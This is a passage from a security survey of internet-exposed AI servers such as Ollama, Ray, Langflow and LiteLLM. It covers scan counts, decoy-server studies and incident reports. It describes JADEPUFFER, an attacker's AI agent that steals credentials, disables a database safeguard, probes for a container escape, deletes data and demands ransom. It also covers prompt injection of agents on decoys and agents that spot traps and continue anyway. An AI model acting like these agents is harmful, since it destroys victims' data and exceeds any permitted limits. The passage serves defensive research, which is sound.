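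SentinelOne's data contain 7.23 million observations, or about 25,000 a day. If the scanner recorded each server roughly once a day, about 25,000 were online at any given time, which is close to Shodan's recent results. Censys' *Ollama Drama* counts the servers visible on a single day, which avoids most of the double counting.

| Count of Ollama servers | Date or period | What it includes | Number |
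|---|---|---|---|
| Hou and colleagues | April 2025 | FOFA records | 155,423 |
| Hou and colleagues | After the April 2025 search | Records that answered without credentials | 22,831 |
| Cisco | September 2025 | Shodan records | About 1,100 |
| LeakIX | February 2026 | Confirmed to have no login | 12,269 |
| insecurestack | April 2026 | Shodan records | Over 25,000 |
| Rapid7 | 10 November 2026 | Open servers whose model lists it examined | 7,675 |
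| Xu and colleagues | 362 days | Every endpoint seen | 152,137 |
| SentinelOne | 293 days | Every host seen | 175,000 |

An estimated 10,000 to 25,000 Ollama servers have been open on a typical day since early 2025, and perhaps fewer by late 2026. The running totals are still useful because an attacker who scans all year has a chance to target every server that was open for even a few days.

Decoys add to all of these counts. Elzer and colleagues ran four that imitate Ollama on its usual port. The more elaborate version can do simple sums, so a scanner that sent a short test question might mistake it for a real model. Hammouchi and Lenzini built a decoy that imitates nine self-hosted AI products on one machine, which a scanner could record as nine exposed services.

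### How Ollama servers end up on the internet

Ollama has no login, and the OLLAMA_HOST setting determines which network addresses it listens on. The default is an address that only the machine itself can reach, but Ollama's instructions for setups with several users change it to 0.0.0.0, which means every address the machine has. If one of those addresses is public and no firewall blocks the port, anyone on the internet can list, run, copy or add models. LeakIX writes that Ollama's maintainers have made clear they don't plan to add a login.

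Operators who use Docker can expose Ollama without changing this setting. Cornelißen explains that Ollama's own Docker example publishes port 11434, and that Docker makes published ports reachable from outside the host by default. Docker also routes traffic to the port around the rules of ufw, a common Linux firewall tool. The port therefore stays open even after an operator blocks it with ufw, and some operators wrongly assume that the server is private.

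Ollama's instructions for remote access have a similar gap. They include examples for nginx, a web server that can pass requests on to other programs, and for two services that give a local program a public address. All of these examples forward requests without requiring a login, so the operator has to add one.

A scan can find an open port but usually can't show which of these routes led to it. ComfyUI is a partial exception because it discloses the options the operator used to start it. Among the ComfyUI servers that returned system details to Hou and colleagues, 41% were running with an option to listen on every address and had no login. In those cases at least, someone chose to open the program to the network, though perhaps only to reach it from another device on the local network.

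### From exposed to vulnerable

Scanners usually rely on version numbers to judge whether a flaw is present. They rarely test for it directly, because the surest test is to exploit it, and doing that to a stranger's server is illegal in many countries. Censys (2026) reported that exposed AI infrastructure grew by 63% in nine months. *The internet's attack surface moves at very different speeds* (Pogorelec, 2026) counts 164,088 addresses in October 2025 and 267,915 in July 2026, across 44 products.

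The largest group was 113,926 servers running n8n, a workflow tool that can connect AI agents to other services and stores the credentials for them. Of the servers that disclosed a version, 76.1% ran one with a known flaw scored 9.0 or higher. *Companies are building with AI — and exposing new security risks* (Sabin, 2026) puts the number of servers with such a flaw at roughly 77,000, which implies that about 101,000 disclosed a version. Sabin adds that the findings don't establish whether the servers can be exploited. An attacker may need an account, or a feature that the operator has turned off. A current version can also be unsafe, as Langflow's automatic login showed.

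Much of the 63% growth may come from one new product, OpenClaw, an AI agent that people run on their own machines. It first had a control panel in January 2026. Censys found two exposed panels six days after the release and 85,478 by 7 April. Sabin reports more than 54,000. If that is the July number, OpenClaw accounts for about half of the increase since October, and the other 43 products together grew by much less than 63%.

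Tests for a login can also mislead. *The AI Supply Chain Has a Security Problem* (Paganini, 2026) reports that researchers at Mysterium VPN found 36,769 exposed AI endpoints, only 2% of them behind an HTTP login, the password prompt built into the web's protocol. The other 98% were not necessarily open, because some services, such as Open WebUI, have their own login page. Almost none of the Open WebUI servers responded to requests from Hou and colleagues.

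Rapid7's scan also found signs that outsiders had used the servers. Anyone can add a model to an open Ollama server, and the model's name stays in the model list until somebody deletes it. According to Cornelißen, the lists on 4,209 of the 7,675 servers (54.8%) contained traces of outside use. Names on 3,091 servers looked like markers from automated checks, and 1,817 servers had models loaded from a bare internet address. Some servers had several kinds of trace.

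These servers had apparently accepted a stranger's commands. That is much stronger evidence than an open port, but it doesn't show that the stranger ran code or stole anything. On 55 servers, model names contained encoded paths to files such as the system's password file. The technique resembles one used to exploit a flaw that Ollama fixed in version 0.1.34, but Rapid7 did not know which versions the servers ran or whether the attempts had worked. Other researchers may have left some of the markers.

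An outsider may be able to run up charges on an operator's account without exploiting any flaw. On 79% of the servers, the list of models included one that runs in Ollama's paid cloud service. If the operator had signed in, strangers could use that account. Rapid7 sent no prompts to the models, so it could not tell how many operators had signed in.

### Servers that scans cannot see

Internet scans find only services that respond to requests from the public internet, so they miss Langflow and Ray servers on private networks. A common estimate of about 7,000 exposed Langflow servers, for example, includes no private installations. An attacker can still use a developer's browser to reach some of these private servers.

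The number of containers that offer a route to root on the host is even harder to measure from outside. A scanner can find a Docker daemon that accepts commands over the network, but Hou and colleagues' survey of AI products did not include Docker. No internet scan can count the containers that have the Docker socket mounted, because the socket is a local file. An exposed Langflow server looks the same to a scanner whether or not the socket is mounted.

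### The 230,000 Ray servers

In November 2025 Oligo Security reported more than 230,000 Ray servers exposed to the internet, up from a few thousand when it first surveyed them in 2024. The figure appeared in its report on the second ShadowRay campaign, a series of attacks on Ray clusters. It is a count of servers that attackers could reach, though some accounts reported it as the number of compromised servers. Attackers had broken into some of them, but the count doesn't show how many.

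No Ray release had a login until late that month, so being exposed was unusually close to being vulnerable. It was therefore reasonable to call most genuine servers in the count vulnerable, but not to call them compromised.

Oligo Security's count is also hard to reconcile with one from Censys, which a month earlier had found only 164,088 addresses for all 44 AI products it searched for. If Ray was one of those products, the two companies must have counted very differently. Oligo Security may have counted several services at one address separately, or included records that Censys would have rejected as decoys or duplicates.

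Hou and colleagues' figure of 365 is no better as a check and is almost certainly far too low. They searched for pages containing "Ray Serve", the name of just one part of Ray. At least 351 of their results were on ports other than 8265, the standard dashboard port, so the search missed nearly all dashboards on that port.

The growth from a few thousand to 230,000 may be partly real, since more companies were using Ray. But Shodan's results for Ollama rose more than twentyfold in seven months, partly because the search engine had improved, and similar improvements could have raised the count for Ray.

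A scanner could check Ray clusters for signs of compromise, much as Rapid7 did with Ollama servers, because an open Ray dashboard lists the cluster's jobs. Unfamiliar mining jobs would be good evidence of a break-in, although an intruder who controls the cluster could hide them.

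## Decoy servers: what attackers do and how soon

An internet scan can show that strangers can reach an Ollama server, but it rarely shows what they do with it. Decoy servers can record this activity, and since nobody has a legitimate reason to use a decoy, almost every request comes from a scanner or an attacker.

Most of the traffic to recent AI decoys was scanning. Only a small part was attempts to take over a server, but some of these began within a day of a flaw becoming public, and some attackers knew the software well. The most detailed case is an attack by JADEPUFFER, the security company Sysdig's name for an attacker who used an AI agent. The attack probably also took place at least partly on a decoy.

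### How a decoy imitates an AI service

To pass for a model server, a decoy has to return a believable list of models and answer prompts, but it doesn't need to run a model. InferD, the decoy that Hammouchi and Lenzini built, imitates nine self-hosted products and five commercial interfaces, and all its responses are prepared in advance. A request for the installed models returns one of 15 to 20 lists, and a prompt returns one of 40 to 60 replies. InferD changes small details each time, such as the number of tokens, to make the repetition less obvious.

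InferD logs each request with its time and source address. If the request contains code, InferD keeps the code but never runs it, although a gap in the logging for its imitation of Jupyter Notebook lost the code submitted there. Docker's usual way of publishing a port can replace every visitor's address with that of the container's own gateway, without any error message, so Hammouchi and Lenzini connected the container directly to the host's network. They also had the host's kernel block any connection opened from the decoy to other machines, so an attacker could not use it against anyone else.

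Elzer and colleagues imitated only Ollama, but more closely. Their four decoys take about as long to respond as a real server would, two to three seconds for a short answer and almost a minute longer if the visitor asks for a model that isn't in memory. Two of the four also keep a record for each visitor, so a model that someone has "downloaded" appears in that person's list. InferD is easier to recognize as a decoy because it answers prompts in milliseconds and fails any question whose answer the visitor can check.

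Neither decoy runs an attacker's code, so both record little beyond the first step of an attack. The decoys in Wiz's *Inside 90 days of attacks on AI infrastructure* evidently ran code, because Wiz could see which programs the attackers started. A decoy that runs code shows the later steps of a break-in, but the intruder may use it to attack others. Researchers can also plant a canary token, a fake key that alerts its owner when somebody tries it, to learn what a thief does after leaving the server.

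Decoys miss attacks that depend on a user's actions. Exploiting CVE-2025-34291, for example, requires a logged-in developer to open a malicious web page, and nobody works on a decoy. Decoys also can't show how often attackers break into real servers, because the researcher chooses the decoy's weaknesses and bait.

### How much of the traffic is an attack

The two academic projects divided their traffic differently:

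| | InferD | Elzer and colleagues' Ollama decoys |
|---|---|---|
| Period | Eight weeks, May to July 2026 | 84 days, June to September 2026 |
| Size | One server, 14 imitated services | Four servers, two in a cloud and two at a university |
| Requests | 24,192 | 290,887 |
| Source addresses | 2,342 | 2,793 |
| Requests for information about the server or its models | At least 64% | 79.4% |
| Requests for a model's output | No total | 19.3% |
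| Requests to download, create, upload or delete a model | No total | 1.4% |
| Requests carrying attack code | 2.5% | No total |

These percentages depend heavily on a few persistent sources. One address sent 63,690 requests to a single Ollama decoy, more than a fifth of all the requests Elzer and colleagues recorded. At InferD, 71% of the sources sent only one request, and three sources sent all 601 requests that contained attack code. Many of the others belonged to known scanning services.

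Most of the 19.3% was testing rather than free use of other people's models. About 60% of the requests to Ollama's main text-generation function asked for simple arithmetic, such as seven times eight. Others asked the model to repeat a number or reverse a string of letters. Elzer and colleagues think the senders were checking whether the server worked and how capable its model was. Only 51 requests asked for code.

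None of these decoys had a model, though, so a thief could not have got useful work from them. Two gave fixed answers, and the other two could do sums and repeat words but little else. Anyone who tested them properly would have moved on, so the data are a poor guide to how much computing time thieves take from real servers. In 172 requests, the sender told the decoy to pose as a more powerful model, perhaps to resell access under a false name.

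Attempted takeovers made up less than 0.1% of all requests, well below the 1.4% given above. Of the 3,983 requests to change models, 3,832 were downloads, and more than half of those named a model apparently chosen to test whether the server would carry out the request. About 100 requests gave a file path or web address in place of a model's name. Some of the senders tried to reach cloud credentials or the machine's login keys, and others tried to make the server contact a machine they had chosen. A few visitors hid instructions for mining cryptocurrency in the description of a new model.

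Some visitors tried to change what a model tells its next user. In 27 requests, the sender tried to add a message claiming that its writer had found a flaw in the system and asking for a Bitcoin donation. Another sender created a character called Drakonchik, with instructions to recruit students and researchers for a supposed AI institute. Both attacks require only an Ollama server that lets strangers create models, not code execution.

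An earlier decoy, an imitation Ollama server, attracted similar traffic. Enterprise Security Tech's *Attackers Are Quietly Mapping the AI Stack* describes more than 91,000 sessions on it between October 2025 and January 2026. One of the two campaigns behind them tried to make servers open outside connections, and the other systematically surveyed exposed models.

Visitors do more when a decoy gives them more to use. OffSeq's *AI-Native security platform* summarises an experiment with a decoy that offered MCP tools without a login from May to July 2026. About 1,000 sources reached it, 596 communicated over MCP and 24 went on to attack, a far larger share than InferD's three out of 2,342. Those 24 ran 628 shell commands, and four tried to escape from the container. Tool calls rose from 39 in May to 877 by mid-July. OffSeq does not name the researchers, which makes the figures hard to check.

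### What the attackers wanted

The three sources that sent code to InferD were seeking credentials. They used a LiteLLM function that tests whether an MCP tool works. To run the test, LiteLLM starts whatever program the request names, so anyone with access to the function can run code.

Hammouchi and Lenzini decoded the submitted program without running it. It would have searched the settings of every process visible to it for about 80 named keys and read LiteLLM's configuration file. It would also have requested temporary credentials from the cloud provider and used them to open the company's stores of secrets. It would then have put everything it collected in the description of a nonexistent tool, which it would have returned in its reply to LiteLLM's test. A firewall that blocks outgoing connections would not have stopped this, because the data would have left in the answer to an incoming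 request. Three days after the first version appeared, two other sources sent an expanded version that also covered Microsoft's cloud and Kubernetes.

Wiz saw attackers use the same LiteLLM function to install a cryptocurrency miner, and identifies the flaw as CVE-2026-42271. Like the earlier attackers, they sent their output back in the description of an invented tool. Two groups are unlikely to have come up with this trick independently, so they probably shared a tool or one copied the other.

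Other attackers on Wiz's decoys were also familiar with AI software. Some read LiteLLM's master key from the running program's memory, because it was not in any file. They asked the model to identify itself, which would help them decide whether to steal its key or use it through the gateway. On the Langflow decoy, an attacker hid a miner in a folder with the same name as the settings folder of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. An administrator of an AI server might well overlook such a folder.

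Wiz also reports that attackers used prompt injection to make AI agents run commands on decoys, including Flowise. The evidence for this is weaker because Wiz saw the commands that ran and the connections that confirmed them, but not the prompts. It reconstructed a likely prompt from published examples. Wiz gives no totals for any of these attacks.

An intruder may want to use the model itself to help with other attacks. In October 2026, the security company Sekoia reported that an attacker had stolen credentials from a decoy Flowise server. The attacker also gave Flowise's AI agent reconnaissance data on real targets and tried to get the agent to help analyse them. This is a single case, so it does not show that the practice is common.

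Elzer and colleagues did not see anyone use their decoys to attack third parties, but their decoys had no model that could have helped with such an attack. Zenity's *Proof Over Prediction*, which covers nearly 10,000 attack attempts on AI decoys, describes such cases. In one, an attacker configured Strix, an AI agent for testing the security of other systems, to run on hijacked infrastructure. A researcher who gives a decoy a working model to make it more convincing may therefore end up helping an attacker.

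### How soon attacks begin

InferD received its first probes within hours of going online, although nobody had advertised it. Attackers also quickly work out how to exploit newly published flaws. Sysdig saw attacks on CVE-2026-33017, the Langflow flaw that let strangers put code into a public flow, about 20 hours after the advisory appeared and before anyone had published exploit code. The advisory explained which option in the request was dangerous, and an experienced attacker probably needed little more than that. The attackers started collecting credentials soon afterwards. Other servers may have been attacked even earlier, since researchers see only the attackers who find their machines.

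Zenity reports a longer gap of up to five days for a flaw in LiteLLM. According to Wiz, attackers often start as soon as the fix appears in a project's public code, before the flaw has a CVE number. An operator who waits for a CVE entry may therefore learn of a flaw after attackers do.

VulnCheck has also seen attacks on CVE-2026-0768 in Langflow. Attacks on the older CVE-2025-3248 go to the same code-validation endpoint and can look much the same, so it is hard to attribute a sighting to one flaw. Either way, attackers are still sending code to that endpoint, and a server that accepts it is in danger.

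Thieves can use a stolen key almost immediately. The blog ai.rud.is (2026) describes decoys that offered visitors a file of fake Amazon cloud credentials, all of them canary tokens. On 29 August, a machine in Tokyo took 17 sets. Within ten seconds, somebody tried them on Bedrock, Amazon's service for running AI models, and chose the cheapest text model. Other machines repeated the routine over the following days. The thieves worked so fast that they had evidently automated both the theft and the test. Revoking a key an hour after noticing a break-in can limit the bill, but it can't prevent the first use.

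The MCP decoy is a second example. Attackers later tried three credentials from it on Amazon's cloud, two of them to run models. Nobody used any of InferD's planted credentials in eight weeks. Hammouchi and Lenzini don't conclude from this that thieves lacked interest, because an attacker first has to find a key, and the program that would have searched for keys never ran.

### JADEPUFFER's attack on a database

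*JADEPUFFER* (Clark, 2026), published on 1 July, describes an extortion attack that Sysdig considers the first documented case in which a language model ran the whole operation. The agent sent more than 600 separate pieces of code, all through one Langflow server, and used that server to attack a second machine.

The agent got in through CVE-2025-3248, the flaw in Langflow's code checker, which had been on CISA's list of exploited vulnerabilities for more than a year. Once it could run code, it searched the server for cryptocurrency wallets, database passwords, and keys to model providers and cloud accounts. It also copied the contents of Langflow's own database. It then looked for other services on the internal network, found a file store that still had its default password, and took a file of credentials from it. To keep its access, it set up a scheduled task that contacted the attacker's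 server every 30 minutes.

The second machine, which was exposed to the internet, ran a MySQL database and Nacos, a program that supplies other services with their settings. The agent logged in to the database with the administrator's password. Clark does not know where that password came from, and Sysdig did not see the agent find it.

The agent then tried to create its own administrator account in Nacos, and this led to the correction that made the case well known:

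1. The agent added an account, but the program it used to scramble the password probably returned nothing, so Nacos stored a blank.
2. Twelve seconds later, the agent tried to log in and failed.
3. After another 12 seconds, it tested Nacos's default password and prepared a simpler password of its own.
4. Nineteen seconds after that, it deleted the faulty account, scrambled the new password by a different method and created the account again.
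5. The next login, 11 seconds later, worked.

The agent repaired the failed login in 31 seconds and made other corrections of this kind. When the database blocked the deletion of data that other tables depended on, the agent's next command turned off that protection before retrying the deletion.

For about eight minutes, the agent also looked for a way out of the container it thought the database was running in. It checked for a Docker socket, among other things, but Clark does not report that it found one. It then encrypted all 1,342 of Nacos's settings, deleted the originals and left a ransom note. Finally, it deleted whole databases and explained in comments why it had chosen them.

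Paying the ransom might not have helped the victim. The agent generated a random encryption key and displayed it once, but did not save it or send it anywhere. Clark concludes that the settings are lost for good, but the agent was reading the output of its other commands, so a copy of the key could have survived in its operator's logs. The payment address is a standard example from Bitcoin's documentation, which a model could have reproduced from its training data, but it also belongs to a live wallet that has received about 46 bitcoin. Clark can't tell whether the model invented the payment details or the operator supplied them.

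### ENCFORGE and the route to the host

In *JADEPUFFER evolves*, Clark (2026) reports that the attacker returned to the same Langflow server after the first report came out. The source address and the email address for ransom payments had not changed, so this was very probably the same operator. This time the operator had a ready-made ransomware program, which Sysdig calls ENCFORGE.

The agent again entered through CVE-2025-3248 and collected credentials. It then found a Docker socket in the Langflow container and confirmed that the daemon was responding, which gave it a possible route to root on the host. It next tried to download ENCFORGE into the container, but the download failed because the file on the attacker's server had a slightly different name from the one the agent requested.

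The agent went on without the file. Within five and a half minutes it had written a series of scripts for getting ENCFORGE onto the host, each correcting a fault in the one before. The early versions could send commands through the socket but guessed which process belonged to the container. A later one queried the Docker daemon to find out. The last version was meant to have the daemon create a privileged container with access to the host's files. It would then copy ENCFORGE across, do a trial run that only listed files, start the encryption, and count the encrypted files to check that it had worked.

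Sysdig obtained a copy of ENCFORGE from the attacker's server and analysed it. The program looks for about 180 file types, and Clark names 22 that hold models, training data or the indexes that AI applications search. Others are ordinary, such as Apple's document formats and password stores. The built-in help text is the best evidence that the developers had AI companies in mind, because it uses two kinds of model file to show how to add further file types.

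ENCFORGE is also better suited to extortion than the improvised code in the database attack. It locks the encryption key with a second key so that only the attacker can unlock it, which means the attacker could restore a victim's files after payment. It cannot send data anywhere, so an attacker using this program alone could not steal files and threaten to publish them, as is common. No antivirus product recognised it when Sysdig checked.

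Clark estimates that rebuilding one customised production model costs between $75,000 and $500,000, and more if the training data is also lost. The estimate comes from a company that sells protection against such attacks. It applies only if the owner has no usable backup, and model files can be backed up like any others.

### Was the Langflow server a decoy?

Clark never says the server was a decoy, but the clues are strong. According to the first report, the agent saved a stolen file "inside the jail", a security term for an enclosure that confines a program, and Sysdig logged the file there as a captured item. Clark also lists the agent's understanding of "planted" text as evidence that a language model was in control, and somebody must have put that text there for an attacker to read. Finally, the attacker could return through the same flaw after Sysdig had published a report about it,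 while Sysdig was still recording. A company that had just suffered a break-in would have updated or disconnected the server.

If the server was a decoy, it probably recorded the attacker's behaviour more completely than a customer's server would have. There is good evidence that the attacker used a language model. Clark points to long explanatory comments in code that the agent used once and discarded, since models often comment throwaway code this way and people seldom do. The agent's corrections also addressed the specific cause of each failure, and it acted on the planted text in sessions weeks apart. Each sign could have another cause, but together they are hard to explain as the work of a fixed script or a person at a keyboard.

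It is less clear whether the agent worked alone throughout. Sysdig could not see the operator's instructions to the agent. The unexplained database password suggests that a person, or an earlier operation, had already chosen the target and provided a way in. Somebody had also prepared ENCFORGE in advance. A person may have watched and approved the agent's steps without leaving a trace in the recordings.

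ai.rud.is (2026) describes an experiment in which AI agents often noticed signs of a decoy and continued anyway. The models were better than people at spotting real vulnerabilities in the same data, at about 77% against 44%. But when a model noted that something looked suspicious, it still went ahead in about 73% of cases. One called a file of passwords an obvious trap and then continued its attack. Decoys may therefore keep working against AI agents that can identify them, at least until developers train the agents to act on their suspicions.

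### What the attacker destroyed

It is unclear whether anyone lost a database in the first attack, because the second machine may have been part of the decoy too. Clark calls it a production server, refers to its owner as the victim and blacks out the names of its databases, which suggests that it belonged to a real organisation. The agent also received replies, such as a successful login, so some system was responding. But Clark does not name the owner or cite any confirmation from them, and Sysdig's account is based on what passed through the Langflow server.

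If the database belonged to a real company, the agent attacked it from a decoy that allowed outgoing connections, which is the kind of attack Hammouchi and Lenzini's kernel rule is meant to prevent. If it was another decoy, the attack harmed nobody, and "the victim's production database server" is a misleading description. The wording suggests a real victim, but neither the loss nor any theft of data has been confirmed. The agent wrote in a comment that it had backed up the databases to another server before deleting them, but Clark found no evidence of a backup.

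There is no sign that ENCFORGE destroyed any real models. Clark reports no encrypted files or victims, and what is known about the program's effects comes from reverse engineering. It may never have run on the Langflow host. The agent's final script was supposed to copy ENCFORGE from the container to the host, but the download into the container had failed, so the script had nothing to copy unless a later attempt succeeded. Clark calls the result a "working host-escape" but publishes no output from the finished script.

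The Docker socket was probably bait too. Langflow doesn't need one, and a researcher would have had good reason to add one to see what an intruder did with it. The case therefore can't be used to estimate how many real Langflow containers have a socket. It does show that an attacker's agent looked for one, recognised its value and within minutes had written a plan to use it.

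## Incident reports: what happened to real systems

Sysdig probably recorded JADEPUFFER on a decoy, but attackers have broken into many working AI systems. The longest-running attacks were on Ray clusters. Oligo Security investigated two campaigns against them, which it named ShadowRay and ShadowRay 2.0. In both, attackers submitted jobs through Ray's dashboard, which had no login at the time. An open dashboard also shows its job history to any visitor, so the researchers could read many of the attackers' commands and the resulting error messages.

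### ShadowRay, 2023 to 2024

By March 2024, Oligo Security had found hundreds of compromised clusters containing thousands of machines. The owners included medical companies, video analytics firms and universities. Most of the clusters already had a cryptocurrency miner or a reverse shell, which is a connection the compromised machine opens to the attacker to receive commands. Attackers like reverse shells because many firewalls block incoming connections but allow outgoing ones.

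The campaign's start date is unclear. The earliest miner Oligo Security noticed dated from 21 February 2024. The company puts the start at 5 September 2023 because internet records show an address involved in the case accepting connections on the relevant port from that day, but an open port doesn't prove that anyone had used it to break in.

On the compromised machines, Oligo Security found database passwords, private login keys, and tokens for OpenAI, the payment service Stripe, the chat service Slack, and the model-sharing site Hugging Face. A thief with a Hugging Face token could replace a company's published model with a tampered one, reaching everyone who downloads it. The job histories show that attackers repeatedly read a file of password hashes, which are scrambled passwords. Most of the other credentials are known only to have been on machines the attackers controlled, but their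 owners still had to treat them as stolen.

Oligo Security valued the machines that might have been compromised at almost a billion dollars. The most expensive GPU machine on Amazon's cloud cost $858,480 a year, or $98 an hour, so a billion dollars would have rented about 1,165 of them for a year. The estimate is a rental price for hardware, some of which the attackers may never have touched, so it is a poor guide to what the attackers earned or what the owners lost.

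### ShadowRay 2.0, 2024 to 2025

In *ShadowRay 2.0*, Lumelsky and Elbaz (2025) describe a larger campaign that Oligo Security discovered in early November 2025. They think it may have begun in September 2024.

The attackers first sent many dashboards a small job that only contacted an internet domain they were watching. If a cluster ran the job, the attackers knew it was open and sent it their real program. When a script failed, they found the reason in Ray's job log, corrected the script and tried again.

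To spread within a cluster, the attackers used an ordinary Ray feature that lets a user choose which machine runs a job. Their script listed every working machine and sent each a copy of the program. To find new victims, they used compromised clusters to send the test job to other people's dashboards. Lumelsky and Elbaz call the result a self-propagating botnet, a network of hijacked machines that recruits more machines by itself. In the sequence they describe, though, the attackers sent the main program to each new cluster after receiving its signal, so the spread still depended on the attackers' systems.

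A scheduled task on each machine fetched the latest script every 15 minutes from a project on GitLab, a site for sharing code. GitLab removed the project on 5 November. The attackers had a replacement running on GitHub five days later, and when GitHub blocked their account on 17 November, they opened another within two hours.

They hid the miners in several ways:

- They gave them the names of routine system programs.
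- They encrypted the mining traffic and sent it through the port that secure websites use.
- Some scripts took only 60% of a cluster's processors and GPUs, leaving enough for the owner's work to continue.

Lumelsky and Elbaz also believe that the attackers concealed GPU mining from Ray. On one cluster, the dashboard showed no GPU activity although 23.9 gigabytes of GPU memory were in use. A loaded but idle model would look the same, so this is weak evidence on its own. Scripts that checked for GPUs and installed a GPU miner are better evidence.

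The attackers were mainly after computing power. One compromised cluster had more than a thousand machines, and 60% of it was running at full load. Several gangs were competing for the same clusters, and these attackers' scripts shut down rival miners and blocked their connections. The attackers also took credentials that gave full control of a company's production database and used a tool for overloading websites.

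One server gave access to a shared drive with a 240-gigabyte archive of a company's source code, models and datasets. Lumelsky and Elbaz write that the archive would be petabytes in size when uncompressed, which is hard to believe because model weights compress poorly. They show that the attackers could reach the archive, but not that the attackers copied it.

### The attribution to TeamPCP

In 2025 Lumelsky and Elbaz described the people behind ShadowRay 2.0 as new attackers. *New Intelligence Links TeamPCP to ShadowRay 2.0* (Lumelsky and Elbaz, 2026) attributes the campaign to TeamPCP, a group that first used that name publicly in late 2025.

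Their strongest evidence is a single internet address that received reverse shells from one victim's cluster until 2 November 2025. Over the next two days, somebody used it to sign in to the GitLab account that hosted the attack scripts, and on 16 November it received reverse shells from a second victim. This activity ties the account closely to the break-ins. The connection to TeamPCP comes from a shared command server and from a domain that the group's GitHub page listed as its official website.

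Lumelsky and Elbaz also trace the group back to mining attacks in 2020, based on reused domains, folder names and scripts. Other criminals could have copied some of these. Lumelsky and Elbaz acknowledge that they can't tell whether the same people were involved throughout or several groups worked closely together.

If the attribution is right, the group soon moved beyond mining. *TeamPCP, An Emerging Force in the Cloud Native and Ransomware Landscape* (Morag, 2026) describes a December 2025 campaign against exposed Docker interfaces, Kubernetes clusters and Ray dashboards. The group first built a network of machines for scanning and for relaying traffic, then planned to use compromised servers for data theft, ransomware, extortion and mining.

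In March 2026 TeamPCP turned to software that other companies install. MITRE lists LiteLLM among the projects where TeamPCP inserted credential-stealing code. An operator who had never exposed a gateway to the internet could therefore have installed the code through an ordinary update.

That month, the group also added a function to one of its Kubernetes scripts to erase machines set to Iran's time zone. Lumelsky and Elbaz couldn't establish whether it destroyed anything, because internet access in Iran was badly disrupted.

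### The LiteLLM gateway

Microsoft investigated a break-in at a LiteLLM gateway that combined credential theft with mining. It is highly confident that the intruders came through the exposed gateway. The evidence fits a chain of two flaws: the one in LiteLLM's tool-testing function, and CVE-2026-48710 in the web framework underneath, which could let a stranger past the login. The attack then proceeded in five steps:

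1. The intruders' code collected keys and passwords from the gateway's environment settings. It had three ways of sending them out, in case the company had blocked one or the machine lacked a program.
2. It downloaded a second program, named it after Python and started it with options that made it look like a system service.
3. This program checked what the machine could do and searched for other people's miners. It then prepared the machine for mining and deleted rivals' scheduled tasks.
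4. Using the stolen database password, the intruders copied the tables of model settings and virtual keys. They sent the contents out in small pieces.
5. They added their own login key to a service account and protected some of their files against deletion.

To speed up mining, the intruders ran a command to load a kernel module, code that runs inside the kernel, which would let them change the processor's settings. Docker's default restrictions prevent a container from loading kernel modules. The way the intruders read the gateway's settings suggests that the gateway ran in a container. If the module did load, either the container had extra privileges or the command ran outside it, but Microsoft does not say which.

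A gateway is worth more to an attacker than a single application server because it holds the keys for many applications. An attacker who breaks into an ordinary chatbot server may find a single virtual key with a limited budget. The gateway stores the provider keys behind all the virtual keys, and the provider keys work without the gateway. Recovery is also harder because the owner has to replace keys at every provider and issue new virtual keys to every team.

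The intruders in the RAGFlow system were quieter and installed no miner. Someone had tested whether the server would contact an outside address several days before the break-in. The intruders added code to copy new provider keys, and it ignored its own errors so that RAGFlow would keep working. An owner who replaced the stolen keys without finding this code would have exposed the new ones too.

In the Kestra intrusion, the intruders put some of the data they collected into the workflow tool's own storage and could presumably retrieve it through the same interface. Microsoft does not report that they used the Docker socket to create a container and become root on the host.

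### Flodrix

In June 2025, the security company Trend Micro reported that attackers were also using CVE-2025-3248, the flaw in Langflow's code checker, to install a program called Flodrix. Its operators use infected machines for distributed denial-of-service attacks, in which many computers send a target so much traffic that it stops working.

The attack took little skill. According to The Hacker News' *New Flodrix Botnet Variant* (2025), the attackers used exploit code somebody else had published. They first gathered information about the server, then ran a short script that downloaded and started Flodrix, which contacted a control server for orders. SC Media's *Flodrix botnet deployed via Langflow security issue* adds that Flodrix can also communicate through Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from, and that its developers based it on older malware called LeetHozer.

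Langflow's developers had released a fix in March. The Cyber Security Agency of Singapore's *Active Exploitation of Critical Vulnerability in Langflow* (2025) warned about the campaign on 19 June, so the attackers were still finding unpatched servers more than two months later.

Flodrix needs only a machine with an internet connection, so a small Langflow test server is worth attacking even if it has no GPU or valuable keys. Its owner may have considered it too unimportant to update.

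### ARTEX and leaked secrets

By November 2026, some attackers were using AI agents to search for credentials that developers had accidentally left in public code. Microsoft's *Threat actors use agentic AI tooling to find and abuse exposed secrets* (2026) describes how they used ARTEX, a framework in which AI agents test a system's defences by attacking it, to search GitHub for the secrets of OAuth applications. An OAuth application is a program that an organisation has authorised to act in its cloud account, and its secret works like a password.

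The attackers' agents then signed in as these applications and took further actions inside the organisations. Jones (2026), in *Hackers enlist Artex to scan GitHub repositories for exposed secrets*, reports that they targeted downstream tenants, other organisations' accounts that the stolen credentials could open.

What an agent can do next depends on the application's permissions. If the application can read the organisation's key store, a cloud service that holds passwords and keys for other systems, one leaked secret can expose many more. These might include the provider keys for a LiteLLM gateway, which the thief could then obtain without attacking LiteLLM. Updating the gateway would not have prevented this.

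Spies use ARTEX as well. Microsoft's *What defenders need to know about ARTEX* (2026) names six groups that have abused it, including Salt Typhoon, which Microsoft links to China, and Onyx Sleet, which it links to North Korea. These groups used ARTEX to speed up work they already did, such as exploring networks, attacking passwords and breaking into web applications.

*Agentic Attacks in the Wild* (McCarthy and Ramati, 2026) reports "explosive growth in successful agentic attacks" over three weeks in November. Some of this growth may reflect better detection, since researchers who know what ARTEX traffic looks like will recognise more of it. McCarthy and Ramati also obtained one operator's leaked logs, so they could examine an attack from both sides.

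### Stolen model access and what it costs

Security researchers call the theft of access to language models "LLMjacking". A thief can use a stolen provider key, a virtual key for someone else's gateway, or a model server that has no login. The thief's requests either add to the owner's provider bill or use the owner's GPU time.

Stolen keys are easy to resell because the buyer never needs to see them. A reseller can put many keys behind its own gateway and sell discounted access to it. When an owner revokes one key, the gateway switches to another, just as LiteLLM switches to another model when one fails. The reseller therefore needs a steady supply of new keys, which would explain why thieves automate collecting them.

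Microsoft and Oligo Security found many keys that intruders took or could have taken, but neither company traced any of them to a buyer. The intruders may have sold the keys, used them for their own work or left them unused.

The possible losses are easier to estimate for hijacked hardware. Lumelsky and Elbaz calculated that one of the compromised Ray clusters would cost more than $3 million a year to rent. Suppose an attacker takes 60% of it for six weeks, about as long as some of TeamPCP's reverse shells stayed open on a Ray cluster:

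$3,000,000 × 0.6 × 42 ÷ 365 ≈ $207,000

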